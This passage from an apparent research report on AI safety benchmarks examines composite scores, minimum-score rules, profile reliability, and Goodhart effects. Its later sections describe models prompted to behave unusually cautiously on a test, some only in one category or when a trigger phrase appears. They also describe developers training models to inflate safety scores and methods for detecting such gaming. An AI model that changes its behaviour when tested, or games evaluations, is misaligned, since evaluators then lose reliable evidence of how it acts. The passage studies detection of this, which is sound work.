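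A second argument for composites, that they need few test items, is a weak reason to publish only one score, because short tests can also estimate separate scores. For the composite of all eight benchmarks with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the models' order at 0.92 with 25 adaptively chosen items. They also used three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each of their factors, which recovered the order at 0.94 on refusal strictness, 0.83 on truthfulness and 0.89 on contextual harm. Together, the three tests used less than 2% of the items.

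A general alignment factor may also exist, as Petrova and Burden concluded from their 24 models. Even if it does, a composite that estimates it well could still be an unreliable guide to any particular behaviour. Suppose 37 behaviours all correlate with one another at 0.54, the average Petrova and Burden found. The total score on 36 of them would correlate at about 0.73 with the remaining one, leaving 47% of its variance unexplained. The total would be useful for comparing models but would give weak assurance to a buyer worried mainly about that one behaviour.

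A minimum score on each component protects such a buyer better, because a high score elsewhere can't make up for a dangerously low one. A rule requiring at least 0.60 on every part of HELM Safety would reject R1 and Grok-4, although both average well above 0.80. Minimum scores suit a task that requires every skill, such as scheduling a meeting.

When a model must reach a minimum score on every component, random error can fail a model whose true scores are all high enough. Suppose a model's true score on each of four components is one standard error above the minimum. It has an 84% chance of passing each test, but only a 50% chance of passing all four if the errors are independent. With ten components, the chance is 18%. Retakes can instead pass a model that should fail. A model whose true score on one component is one standard error below the minimum has a 16% chance of passing on one attempt,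 but a 50% chance of passing at least once in four. The evaluator should set minimum scores only for the few components where failure is unacceptable, use many test items for each of them, and fix the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator can then use average scores to rank the models that pass.

Publishing a profile of all the components lets each reader apply different weights. Profiles are only informative if the differences within them are real, which was the main problem with skill ratings from assessment centres. For two tests with the same reliability, the reliability of the difference between a model's scores is

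(reliability − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the tests. If both tests have a reliability of 0.80, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.78 when they correlate at 0.10 but only 0.50 when they correlate at 0.60. In the second case, half of the variation in the apparent strengths and weaknesses is noise. Profiles are therefore most useful when the components have little in common, which is also when a single score hides the most.

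### After developers start training for the score

Once a composite score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. When the composite is an average, the easiest way to raise it is often to improve the component with the most room to rise. If the developer of Grok-4 raised its HarmBench score from 0.40 to 0.98 by training it to refuse more direct requests, its HELM Safety average would rise by 0.116. Even if the extra refusals lowered its XSTest score by 0.20, the average would rise by 0.076.

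Similar training can make unrelated scores rise together, as it may have done in Petrova and Burden's data, and can also make a composite worse at predicting results. For example, the four tests that correlate at only 0.10 with each other have a total that correlates at 0.53 with negotiation results. That correlation would fall if half of the developers trained on similar test items and this raised their models' totals by two standard deviations without changing how the models negotiate.

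| | Before training for the tests | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Reliability of the total | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of the total with negotiation results | 0.53 | 0.37 |

An evaluator who looked only at reliability would think the composite had improved. To notice the decline, they have to keep running some negotiations and comparing the results with the scores. If developers train for the composite by making their models cooperate better in general, the negotiation results should improve too, and the score may remain a good guide.

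A minimum score for each component keeps developers from ignoring a weak one, but gives them little reason to raise it far above the minimum. Secret test items help with or without minimum scores, as long as the evaluator replaces them often and draws them from scenarios that the developers haven't seen.

Answers to individual items can reveal some kinds of gaming that an average conceals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to make models unusually cautious during a HarmBench test. Some were cautious on every item, some only in their weakest category and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured how improbable each model's pattern of passes and failures was and flagged those above a threshold, which wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. This caught 90% of the runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those where a trigger phrase made it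 cautious.

The check that uses item-level answers caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model's level with its earlier level caught 84% of these runs. Auditors need item-level answers for the first check and earlier results for the second, so evaluators should keep both even if they publish only one number. All of these models were following a prompt, and a model that had learned to hide the change might be harder to catch.

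### The check that each claim needs

People use a composite score to support several different claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench rank six models in the same order but differ on which would pass. Some agent-safety benchmarks rank models in different orders.

| Claim about the composite | Check it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
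| Model A ranks above model B | The order holds under other reasonable weights and in repeated runs, and the gap is larger than the margin of error | A higher average in one run |
| This model meets the pass mark | The pass mark requires the same conduct in every framing, the error near it is small, and no critical component is below its own minimum | A high rank among the models tested |
| The score predicts behaviour in a new scenario | The score predicts results in held-out scenarios, for model families left out of the fitting, better than general capability does alone | High internal consistency |
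| The score measures one trait | One factor reproduces the correlations across different scenarios, judges and scoring methods, and does so in every framing | A large first factor, or a good forecast |
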